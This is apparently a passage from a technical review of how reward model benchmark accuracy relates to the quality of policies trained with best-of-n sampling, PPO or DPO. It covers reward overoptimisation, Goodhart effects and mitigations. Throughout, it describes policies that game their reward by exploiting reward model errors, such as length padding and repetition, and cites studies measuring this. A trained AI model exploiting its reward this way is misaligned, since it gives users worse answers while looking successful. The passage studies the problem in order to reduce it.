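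The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. It is also probably too high, because it is the highest of many noisy correlations, each for a different combination of measure and subject area. The benchmark and the outcome both consist of votes on the same website, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same pool of conversations as the benchmark. The correlation therefore supports choosing a benchmark that resembles the intended use, but it is weaker evidence that accuracy predicts quality in general.

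The votes also don't measure whether the policies became more factual. Based on the published scores, average accuracy at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers had a correlation of about 0.6 with the ratings. The team notes that correctness and human preference don't always match.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The team thinks this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training.

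### RewardBench 2 and the origin of the reward model

Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models, 113 of them with best-of-n sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual recall, following instructions and general helpfulness, and each reward model picked one answer per question. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and the test performance of the answers they picked was 0.87.

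The correlation is this high partly because the reward models varied widely in quality. Results are easier to predict when some reward models are terrible than when all are decent. The choice of policy also helped. The team tried stronger policies, but too many of the 16 answers those policies gave were already correct, which left few differences for the reward models to detect.

For reinforcement learning, they ran PPO on the same policy with 17 reward models, including some they had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The table shows the range of scores in each group. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their scores are not comparable.

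| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poor scorers | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

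The starting policy scored 54.1 on the PPO tests. In the first group, benchmark scores nearly 19 points apart made almost no difference to the trained policy. The three reward models in the last group had the best benchmark and best-of-16 results, but hardly improved the policy when used with PPO. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points.

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.7 across all 17 runs, but about −0.7 without the three reward models that scored poorly. A developer would rarely consider a reward model that scores 6.1, so the second figure better reflects the choice developers face.

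Malik and colleagues attribute most of the drop to *lineage*, meaning which language model the reward model started from. In a fairly clean comparison, with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, a reward model built on Tulu raised the policy's score to 60.4, while policies trained with two built on Llama Instruct scored 54.5 and 55.8. Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same base model, so even a modest difference in lineage can apparently matter.

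The reason for the drop is unclear. The team found that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. This could pull a policy towards another model's tendencies, but nobody has shown that it causes the drop.

Other studies suggest that a reward model doesn't always need to share a lineage with the policy it trains. InternLM2-7B-Reward has no connection to Llama, yet in the PPE experiment it trained the third-best of the nine Llama policies. That experiment used DPO, where a mismatch may matter less because the answers are fixed in advance. But the same reward model also worked well when Ma and colleagues used it to train a small Qwen policy with PPO.

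### Newer and smaller experiments

Ma and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on Personalized RewardBench, their benchmark of individual users' requirements, predicts how well a policy meets those requirements. They used six reward models and a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. A judge graded the answers against each user's criteria. The starting policy scored 0.136. All figures below are averages over the benchmark's three subject areas.

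| Reward model | Accuracy | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model gave the best results, but the least accurate came a close second. For best-of-n sampling, the squared rank differences add up to 26, so Spearman's correlation between accuracy and results is $1 - 6 \times 26/210$, or 0.26. For PPO it is 0.37. With six reward models, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily arise by chance.

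Ma and colleagues put more weight on another measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which depends mainly on whether the top of the ranking is correct. Their benchmark scored 0.92 for best-of-n sampling and 0.93 for PPO, against about 0.66 to 0.70 for two existing personalised benchmarks. But under their formula, any ranking that puts the best of the six reward models first scores at least 0.90, so the high scores show little more than that the benchmark identified the best model. That is still the most useful thing for a benchmark to identify, and the two older benchmarks did worse at it.

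*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also tested RewardBench 2, by training several language models with reinforcement learning and measuring their improvement with a reference reward. Reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with this improvement. Their accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted it much better.

The table below brings the main comparisons together, along with the seven policies that Lai and colleagues trained or tested for R-Align.

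| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Outcome measure | How well accuracy predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10, in 90 combinations | Best of 1,280 | Reference reward | Spearman 0.75 |
| Same study | Same | PPO | Reference reward | Spearman 0.61 (0.48 when repeated) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Votes on Chatbot Arena | 0.77 for PPE human comparisons, negative for RewardBench |
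| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Seven tests | 0.87 |
| Same study | 17 | PPO | Nine tests | Level from 49.8 to 68.5, lower with mismatched reward models |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 judges | RL | Eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best of 16 | Judge with each user's criteria | Spearman 0.26 |
| Same study | 6 | PPO | Same | Spearman 0.37 |
| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | Several | RL | Reference reward | Negative for RewardBench 2 |

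The correlations aren't strictly comparable because the studies differ so much in how their reward models were selected. The two highest correlations for best-of-n sampling come from sets that included very noisy or very poor reward models.

### Why best-of-n sampling is easier to predict

In both of the larger studies that tried the two methods, accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results, mainly because best-of-n sampling does not change the policy. The reward model chooses among answers from the starting policy, so a test on similar answers covers most of those it will score. PPO keeps changing the policy in response to the scores. If the reward model overrates an unusual kind of answer, the policy can learn to write more answers of that kind, even if they were too rare at the start to appear in any test.

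This also limits the damage from best-of-n sampling. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, best-of-n sampling with each of the six reward models scored between 0.179 and 0.226, above the starting policy's 0.136. With PPO and no KL penalty, the scores ranged from 0.077 to 0.333, and two of the six policies scored below the starting policy.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model gave similar results in best-of-n sampling, according to a stronger reference reward. When the researchers used them for PPO, two of the three soon made the policy worse, which a developer could not have predicted from the best-of-n results.

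PPO results also depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a judge that had received extra training reached a peak rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with the original judge was rated 542. The judge with extra training looks much better than the original if training stops at the peak and slightly worse if it stops at step 460, although its accuracy on a fixed test is the same at both points. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each of their PPO runs, so their results don't show any later decline.

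Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. In some cases the reward model has little influence. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes runs in which the policy wrote eight answers to each question. In 57% of these groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so even a perfect judge of correctness would have given the policy nothing to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks the share of groups in which a judge gives every answer the same reward.

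However, a reward model's error doesn't always grow as the policy changes. In the *Calibrated Decision Rewards* runs, the judge's rewards were slightly too low on average, by 0.04 to 0.06, and this gap stayed steady through all 100 training steps. The runs were short and every question had an answer key, so the result may not extend to long answers.

### Which qualities the benchmarks test

A benchmark that perfectly predicted the outcome would still be useful only if both measured what users care about. Most of the outcomes in the table are overall scores, votes, or tests with one checkable answer, and none of them measures factuality, relevance and completeness separately in long answers.

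RewardBench 2 has 475 prompts for factuality. To get wrong answers, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary mistakes and told language models to insert subtle errors. Two language models judged which answers were accurate, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of examples on which the models disagreed. The ordinary mistakes were harder for reward models to detect, but the inserted errors make up slightly more than half of the set. A policy in training makes ordinary mistakes, so the factuality score probably overstates how many of them a reward model will catch.

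Of the six domains, factuality had the highest correlation with the average best-of-n result. Yet PopQA, a test of factual recall, was among the outcomes the benchmark as a whole predicted least well. One likely reason is that if the policy hasn't learned a fact, its 16 answers may not include a correct one for the reward model to select.

The Focus subset, which tests for staying on topic, has 495 prompts. The wrong answers respond to a slightly different question. For example, the user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss its effects on the environment or on later international relations. The best reward model gets 98.4% of these prompts right. But Focus doesn't test for repetition and digressions, which can fill an answer even when it addresses the right question. Wu and colleagues' policy produced answers like this when it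 copied long passages.

The separate scores can still reveal a trade-off that the average hides. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on two preference datasets:

| Training data | Average | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 63.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 |
| Skywork | 66.7 | 62.9 | 93.7 |
| Both | 68.2 | 73.3 | 88.9 |

A developer comparing the first two by their averages would pick the Skywork version, although it is 11 points worse at spotting factual errors. Combining the datasets recovers nearly all of those 11 points.

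RewardBench 2 has no subset for completeness. A benchmark of long answers seems a natural place for one, since they have room to cover everything the question calls for. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains questions and answers in five categories: general questions, questions with retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Every answer has at least 200 tokens, and many have thousands.

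For each prompt outside mathematics, GPT-4o wrote criteria, scored the answers on them and added up the weighted scores. A second language model then checked that the chosen answer was better than three rejected ones. Some of the criteria may well concern completeness, but the benchmark records only which answer was best overall, so it has the same limitation as a single preference label.

The results are harder to interpret because chosen answers are longer on average than rejected ones, at 1,463 tokens versus 1,013 for general questions and 995 versus 640 for questions with documents. Huang and colleagues point out that longer answers often contain more useful information, which is reasonable for questions that call for detail. But a preference for longer answers would also raise a reward model's accuracy here.

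Reward models with similar overall scores can also differ widely by task. A small Skywork reward model scored 74.9% overall and a 70-billion-parameter one built on Llama scored 74.4%. The Skywork model led by 87.5% to 59.7% on general questions but trailed by 57.3% to 77.5% on questions with documents.

The benchmark includes a cleaner test of factuality. Huang and colleagues took answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted false statements at various points in one copy and similar but true statements at the same points in another, so the two copies differ in little besides accuracy. GPT-4o was worse at finding the errors in longer answers, and it missed more of them in the middle than at either end. A conventional Skywork reward model handled long answers better but mainly detected errors near the end. If that pattern holds more widely, training might do less to discourage false statements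 early in an answer. The team tested only these two reward models this way and didn't train any policies.

### Choosing a reward model with a benchmark

A benchmark score is most useful for ruling out bad reward models. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the three reward models that scored below 42 all produced worse policies than the nine higher-scoring models of the same origin. For best-of-n sampling, the score is also a reasonable way to choose among the remaining models, especially if the benchmark's prompts resemble users' prompts.

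Small differences in benchmark accuracy between good reward models are a poor basis for choosing one for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. Developers can then apply the recipe to their policy's base model, using prompts like those in their own training run. This takes more compute than downloading a reward model, but much less than running PPO with every candidate.

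A developer can also measure accuracy on pairs suited to the planned training. The evidence favours prompts close to those in training and, for PPO, pairs that compare very good answers with middling ones. The developer can then run a best-of-n trial on the same prompts, which requires no training. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the best-of-16 ranking of the six reward models was almost identical to the PPO ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, however, the three reward models that did best in best-of-16 sampling were among the worst in PPO, so a short training run with the last few candidates is still worthwhile.

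A developer who cares about completeness will probably have to write a test for it. Huang and colleagues' method of inserting errors would be easy to adapt. The developer could take a complete answer, replace one required fact with a true but unnecessary sentence of the same length, and check whether the reward model scores the altered version lower.

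## How optimisation magnifies a reward model's errors

Suppose one answer in 200 contains an invented quotation, and the reward model rewards quotations so heavily that it scores these answers above all others. About 1% of the pairs in a test set will include such an answer, so the fault lowers pairwise accuracy by at most one percentage point. But best-of-n sampling selects an answer with an invented quotation whenever one is among the candidates, which happens on 8% of prompts with 16 candidates and on 99% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can amplify the fault even more.

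Optimisation magnifies a reward model's errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". How much damage optimisation does depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes, which can be very different for two reward models with the same accuracy.

### Random errors

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* starts from the simplest case, in which the proxy reward $r$ is the true quality $r^*$ plus independent noise $z$:

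$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_r^2), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Choosing answers for a high $r$ selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If an answer's proxy reward is $c$ points above average, its true quality is on average $d \times c$ points above average, where

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$$

So $d$ is the share of a proxy gain that is real, and it also determines the accuracy. For two randomly chosen answers, the difference in proxy reward and the difference in true quality are normal variables with mean zero and correlation $\sqrt{d}$. The reward model orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. The paper writes the probability of this as an integral and solves it numerically, but a standard result for two correlated normal variables gives a closed form:

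$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}, \qquad d = \sin^2\!\Big(\pi\big(\text{accuracy}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)$$

The table applies this to best-of-16 sampling. Both gains are in standard deviations of true quality, and a perfect reward model would gain 1.77.

| Accuracy | Real share of the gain, $d$ | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 5.71 | 0.55 |
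| 70% | 0.35 | 3.00 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.86 | 1.68 |

At 70% accuracy, about two thirds of the apparent gain is noise, but the chosen answers still get 59% of the improvement that a perfect reward model would have achieved. Random noise makes the proxy reward too optimistic without ever making optimisation harmful, since $d$ stays the same however many candidates the policy writes. (Accuracy here means agreement with true quality. Real labels contain mistakes of their own, so a measured accuracy of 70% would correspond to a somewhat higher $d$.)

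The paper's own reward models didn't all fit this curve. Some pairs of proxy and reference reward with similar accuracy behaved differently in best-of-n sampling. With one reference reward, quality hardly fell as the number of candidates grew, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy. The researchers changed the training labels only by flipping some at random, so random label mistakes can apparently produce a reward model whose errors aren't random.

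### A length bias of the same size

All the numbers in the table still hold if the reward model's error is a bonus for length instead of noise, provided that length is normally distributed and unrelated to quality, and that the bonus varies as much from answer to answer as the noise did. At 75% accuracy, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is again 1.25 standard deviations better than average, and the other half of the proxy gain now comes from length. If the starting policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 40, the chosen answers average about 250 words.

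With reinforcement learning, the two reward models are no longer equivalent, although accuracy on the original test pairs is still 75%. Random noise is specific to individual answers, so a policy has no general way to get more of it on a new prompt. But it can learn to write longer answers to every prompt, and here each extra 40 words earns as much reward as a standard deviation of quality. The policy's knowledge limits the quality of its answers, but the reward sets no limit on their length. The proxy reward can therefore keep rising until answers reach the developer's maximum length, while quality stays flat or falls as padding builds up.

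Reward models learn to favour length, and labels can introduce other biases of this kind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) looks at shifts in judgement that raters share because they work under similar conditions. Neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random label noise, but the paper argues that a shared shift biases rewards in a consistent direction, that standard training doesn't remove this bias, and that optimising the policy can make it more visible.

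### Why low average error is not enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied the general problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A simplified version with one prompt shows the main idea. Let $q(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ in the reward model's data, $r$ the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. The average error is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_y q(y)\,\big|\hat r(y) - r(y)\big|$$

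If the reward model's average error on the data is $\varepsilon$, an answer $y$ that has probability $q(y)$ in that data can have an error of at most $\varepsilon/q(y)$. If every possible answer has a probability of at least $q_{\min}$, the answer with the highest learned reward is at most $2\varepsilon/q_{\min}$ worse than the best answer under the true reward. A low enough average error therefore guarantees a good policy, provided the data cover every answer the policy could give.

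Language models can give so many possible answers that $q_{\min}$ is practically zero, which makes the guarantee useless. If a terrible answer has a probability of one in a million, overrating it by 10 points adds only 0.00001 to the reward model's average error. But a policy that finds this answer can give it every time. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because the answer would almost never appear in a test pair.

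Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for decisions made over many steps. For any fixed level of error above zero, a reward model can stay within that level on some data distributions and still lead to a very poor policy. This can happen when the total probability in the data of everything a bad policy does is less than the allowed error. They show that similar problems remain when training penalises distance from a starting policy. These worst-case results show that a dangerous reward model could stay within the error limit, but not that ordinary training tends to produce one.

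### The first systematic measurement

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how this plays out in training. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of their small proxy reward models, either with best-of-n sampling or with PPO and no KL penalty. The reference reward rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy reward went on climbing. With $D=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in reference reward:

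$$R_{\text{bon}} = D\,(a_{\text{bon}} - b_{\text{bon}} D), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = D\,(a_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{RL}} \log D)$$

Roughly, $a$ is the benefit of optimisation and $b$ is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at $D = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. For RL, it peaks at $D = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it with 60,000. The RL formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

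Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their errors came to dominate more slowly. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped a lot, even though training four times on the same data made no difference. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs were equally robust to best-of-n sampling, whatever their size. This supports the use of ordinary test scores, but only for reward models from one family with one source of labels.

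If the proxy's errors were only random noise, the reference reward would never fall as the proxy rose. Gao and colleagues therefore distinguish *regressional* Goodhart, the constant loss due to noise, from *extremal* Goodhart, where optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and apply this rule at lengths where it no longer holds. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart explains most of the decline in the reference reward, which is a plausible reading of the curves, but they didn't test it separately.

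One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 candidates, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a reference reward of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a reference reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles. Its reference reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the reference reward isn't reliable for individual answers either.

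### Measurements on newer models

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* shows the same rise and fall in Qwen3 models that write stories. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, a judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy on that choice. The reference reward was a 32-billion-parameter judge that agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories. Policies lost an average of 60 rating points between their peak and the end of training with judges that gave only a verdict, and an average of 130 with judges that reasoned first.

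When the judge reasoned first, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The two results may be compatible, since training steps and KL divergence are different measures, but a developer who uses a small policy to choose a training length could easily train a large one for too long.

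In one run, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint, the one with the highest reference rating, began with the same line. A developer watching only that rating would not have noticed the repetition.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. In its theoretical model, no method can raise average quality by more than

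$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ is well above $\log(pM)$, moving further from the starting policy adds no real quality, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to say which of the new answers are good.

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reference reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only about 40% when $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000. This formula fitted very closely ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest proxy), but $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), so the experiment shows that returns diminish steeply but doesn't establish the exact formula. The researchers also only selected and reweighted the starting policy's answers, and did not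 train a policy.

DPO and related methods don't use a separate reward model, but the policies they train get worse in a similar way as they move far from the starting policy, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### Limiting the KL divergence

The easiest remedy is to keep the policy close to where it started, with a KL penalty or by stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' RL runs, the two methods were equivalent. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same reference reward, but those trained with it had a higher proxy reward, so the gap between the two rewards was larger. The team warns that this result could depend on its training settings.

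A tight KL limit also blocks real improvement. In the story-writing experiments, the peak reference rating was 357 with the strongest regularisation and 1122 with the weakest, and even weaker regularisation might do better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* suggests letting the limit grow with $\log M$, so that ten times as many comparisons would justify raising it by about 2.3. But a limit that suits best-of-n sampling can't be applied unchanged to RL, which Gao and colleagues found to use far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

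Whether a KL limit offers any protection depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail completely when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the starting policy gives some useless answer with probability $q$, and the trained policy gives it a small fraction $\alpha$ of the time. The KL divergence is then approximately

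$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q}$$

With $q$ at one in a million and $\alpha$ at 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.09. If the reward model gives that answer 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10, although 99% of the answers are unchanged and the rest are useless. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average reward by at most 0.43 points.

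The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to be light-tailed. They searched for high-scoring strings of text with a method for attacking language models, and the best string scored only about 1.9 points above an average answer. It was also so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13, while raising the average reward by only 0.02 points. A developer can also rule out this kind of failure by capping the reward.

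The paper proves that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. The length bias in the example above meets the conditions on the errors, and a policy that made the best possible use of its KL divergence would gain quality and length equally. But the theorem describes the mathematical optimum, while actual training follows whichever improvement comes first, and longer answers are easier to learn than more knowledgeable ones. Singhal and colleagues found that nearly all of the gain in reward on WebGPT came from length.

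### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results, so that an answer can't win because of just one model's quirks. For each task and model size, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained language models five times. The pretrained models differed only in their random seed. The reward models' accuracies were nearly identical. For one size and task, they averaged 68.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Yet on both tasks with preference data, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time, and they disagreed more as RL went on.

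Ensembles of five reward models were more robust than single models, particularly when each member was pretrained separately, which is expensive because it means pretraining a language model five times. Even then, errors shared by all the members persisted. Policies trained for factuality wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for overall summary quality wrote ones that were too long. The factuality reward models were 87% to 91% accurate, depending on size, but were not trained to penalise omissions.

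Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error matters. If each of $J$ reward models has error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If reward models are each 75% accurate, with normally distributed errors as before, averaging five of them would raise accuracy to 87% if their errors were unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five raises accuracy to 79%, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to only 80%.

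Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can't reveal errors that all its members share. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if long answers really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't separate these two cases. To tell them apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as judgments from human reviewers or from a fact-checker that doesn't depend on the same training data.

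### Refreshing the preference data

A developer can also collect new labels on the trained policy's own answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. If the new answers are full of padding and the labellers dislike it, the next reward model learns to penalise padding. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance $D$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model, and the coefficients don't change, the reference reward goes up by

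$$b_{\text{RL}}\,D\log k$$

Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The loss to random noise, which they associate with $a$, remains.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF on a small policy, using a larger reference reward model to provide labels on 1,000 prompts per round. After the first round, the reference reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL values, and the gap between the proxy and reference rewards had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained at the end.

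Training on the data from all rounds worked best, though training the reward model then takes more compute with every round. Using only the latest data also clearly beat the first round. Since the amount of data was the same, the improvement must have come from labelling more relevant answers. Restarting from the original policy each time was safest, though it gives up the progress made so far. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had overoptimised.

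The labels in this experiment were right by definition, because the reference reward model also scored the outcome. New labels from human labellers can't correct an error that the labellers don't notice, such as a false statement in confident prose.

New labels also cost money in every round. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model during RL without new labels. The reward model also takes the policy's internal activations as input, and the method adjusts only a small part of the reward model after each training step. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the policy's win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points, or by 2.9 to 6.1 points after adjusting for length. However, for each prompt, the update treats the answer the reward model scored highest as better than the one it scored lowest. If the reward model overrates long answers, the updates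 will therefore keep training it to prefer them.

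## When a less accurate reward model trains a better policy

Other things being equal, a more accurate reward model should train a better policy, but two studies report exceptions. In a 2024 experiment, policies did best with moderately accurate reward models. A 2025 theory explains how a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still train a policy very slowly, though neither study shows that accuracy itself does harm.

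### Reward models stopped at different points

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model for each of the three qualities in QA-FEEDBACK and saved copies of each model at stages from nearly untrained to fully trained. The last column gives the accuracy of guessing on this dataset.

| Reward model | Training steps | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
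| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64–77% | about 68% |
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49–69% | about 52% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44–70% | 50% |

They then used these copies to train three small policies (T5-small, T5-base and T5-large) with PPO, stopping a run if the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy passed 20. At regular intervals, three separate reward models scored the policy's answers. For every quality and every policy size, the highest score came from training with a moderately accurate reward model, not the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues conclude that very accurate reward models make a policy overfit, while moderately accurate ones keep training stable.

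### How much the experiment can show

The saved copies of the reward model differ in more than accuracy, because a reward model's scores usually become more spread out as it trains. The published settings list a single mean (−0.45) and standard deviation (8.3) for rescaling the completeness scores. If the team applied these to every copy, the early copies probably gave the policy a much weaker reward than the later ones. A difference between two trained policies could then come from the reward model's accuracy, the scale of its scores, or anything else that changes with training time.

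The best result also comes from a grid of many reward models and many checkpoints. If ten reward models were equally good and chance decided which one trained the best policy, the most accurate would win only one time in ten. It would win none of nine independent comparisons (three qualities at each of three policy sizes) 39% of the time. The real comparisons share reward models and evaluators, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. The experiment is still evidence against a large gain from the last few points of accuracy, because with such a gain the most accurate reward models should have won at least some of the comparisons.

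The evaluators have the same accuracies as Wu and colleagues' reward models (69.6% to 77.8%), so they are probably the same models. If the factuality evaluator misjudges 22.2% of sentences at random, a real difference of 10 points between two policies would appear as 5.6 points. The same difference in relevance would appear as 3.9 points. Random mistakes only shrink a difference, but systematic ones, such as a tendency to flag correct paraphrases as errors, can reverse it. The most accurate reward models had the most in common with these evaluators, which should have helped the policies they trained, so it is somewhat surprising that those policies still did worse.

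The overfitting explanation isn't well supported. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on test data, so a reward model that had memorised its training data would not have scored highest. The most accurate reward model might still have generalised badly to the answers the policy wrote later, but they didn't measure accuracy on those. They compared the rewards and KL divergence in each run instead, and found a different pattern for each quality. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that trained the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher but less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness.

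Chen and colleagues used one random seed and published the main results as surface plots without a table of scores, so it is hard to tell how big the advantage was. The plots show each quality separately, so a policy that gained relevance may have lost factuality. No people judged the answers. The team calls for tests with larger models and other datasets.

### Why the gaps between scores matter

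Razin and colleagues cite this experiment as one of their reasons for asking what accuracy leaves out. Their explanation is about the size of the gaps between scores. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$, they define *reward variance* as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

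where $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from the policy. Reward variance is therefore half the average squared gap between two of the policy's own answers. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a large gap between two answers the policy almost never gives adds next to nothing.

Suppose a policy gives four answers with equal probability, and their true qualities are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and so ranks all six pairs correctly. A second reward model spreads its scores evenly from 0 to 1 but swaps two neighbouring answers, so it ranks five of the six pairs correctly.

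| Reward model | Accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Small gaps, perfect order | 100% | 0.000125 |
| Large gaps, one swap | 83% | 0.139 |

Now let the policy have one adjustable number, or *logit*, for each answer. An answer's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its logit. If training takes very small steps with no KL penalty, each logit changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

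where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains ground if it scores above average, and it gains faster if the gap is larger or the policy already gives it often. It follows that average true quality, $V^*$, rises at the rate

$$\frac{dV^*}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r^*(y)-V^*\big)\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

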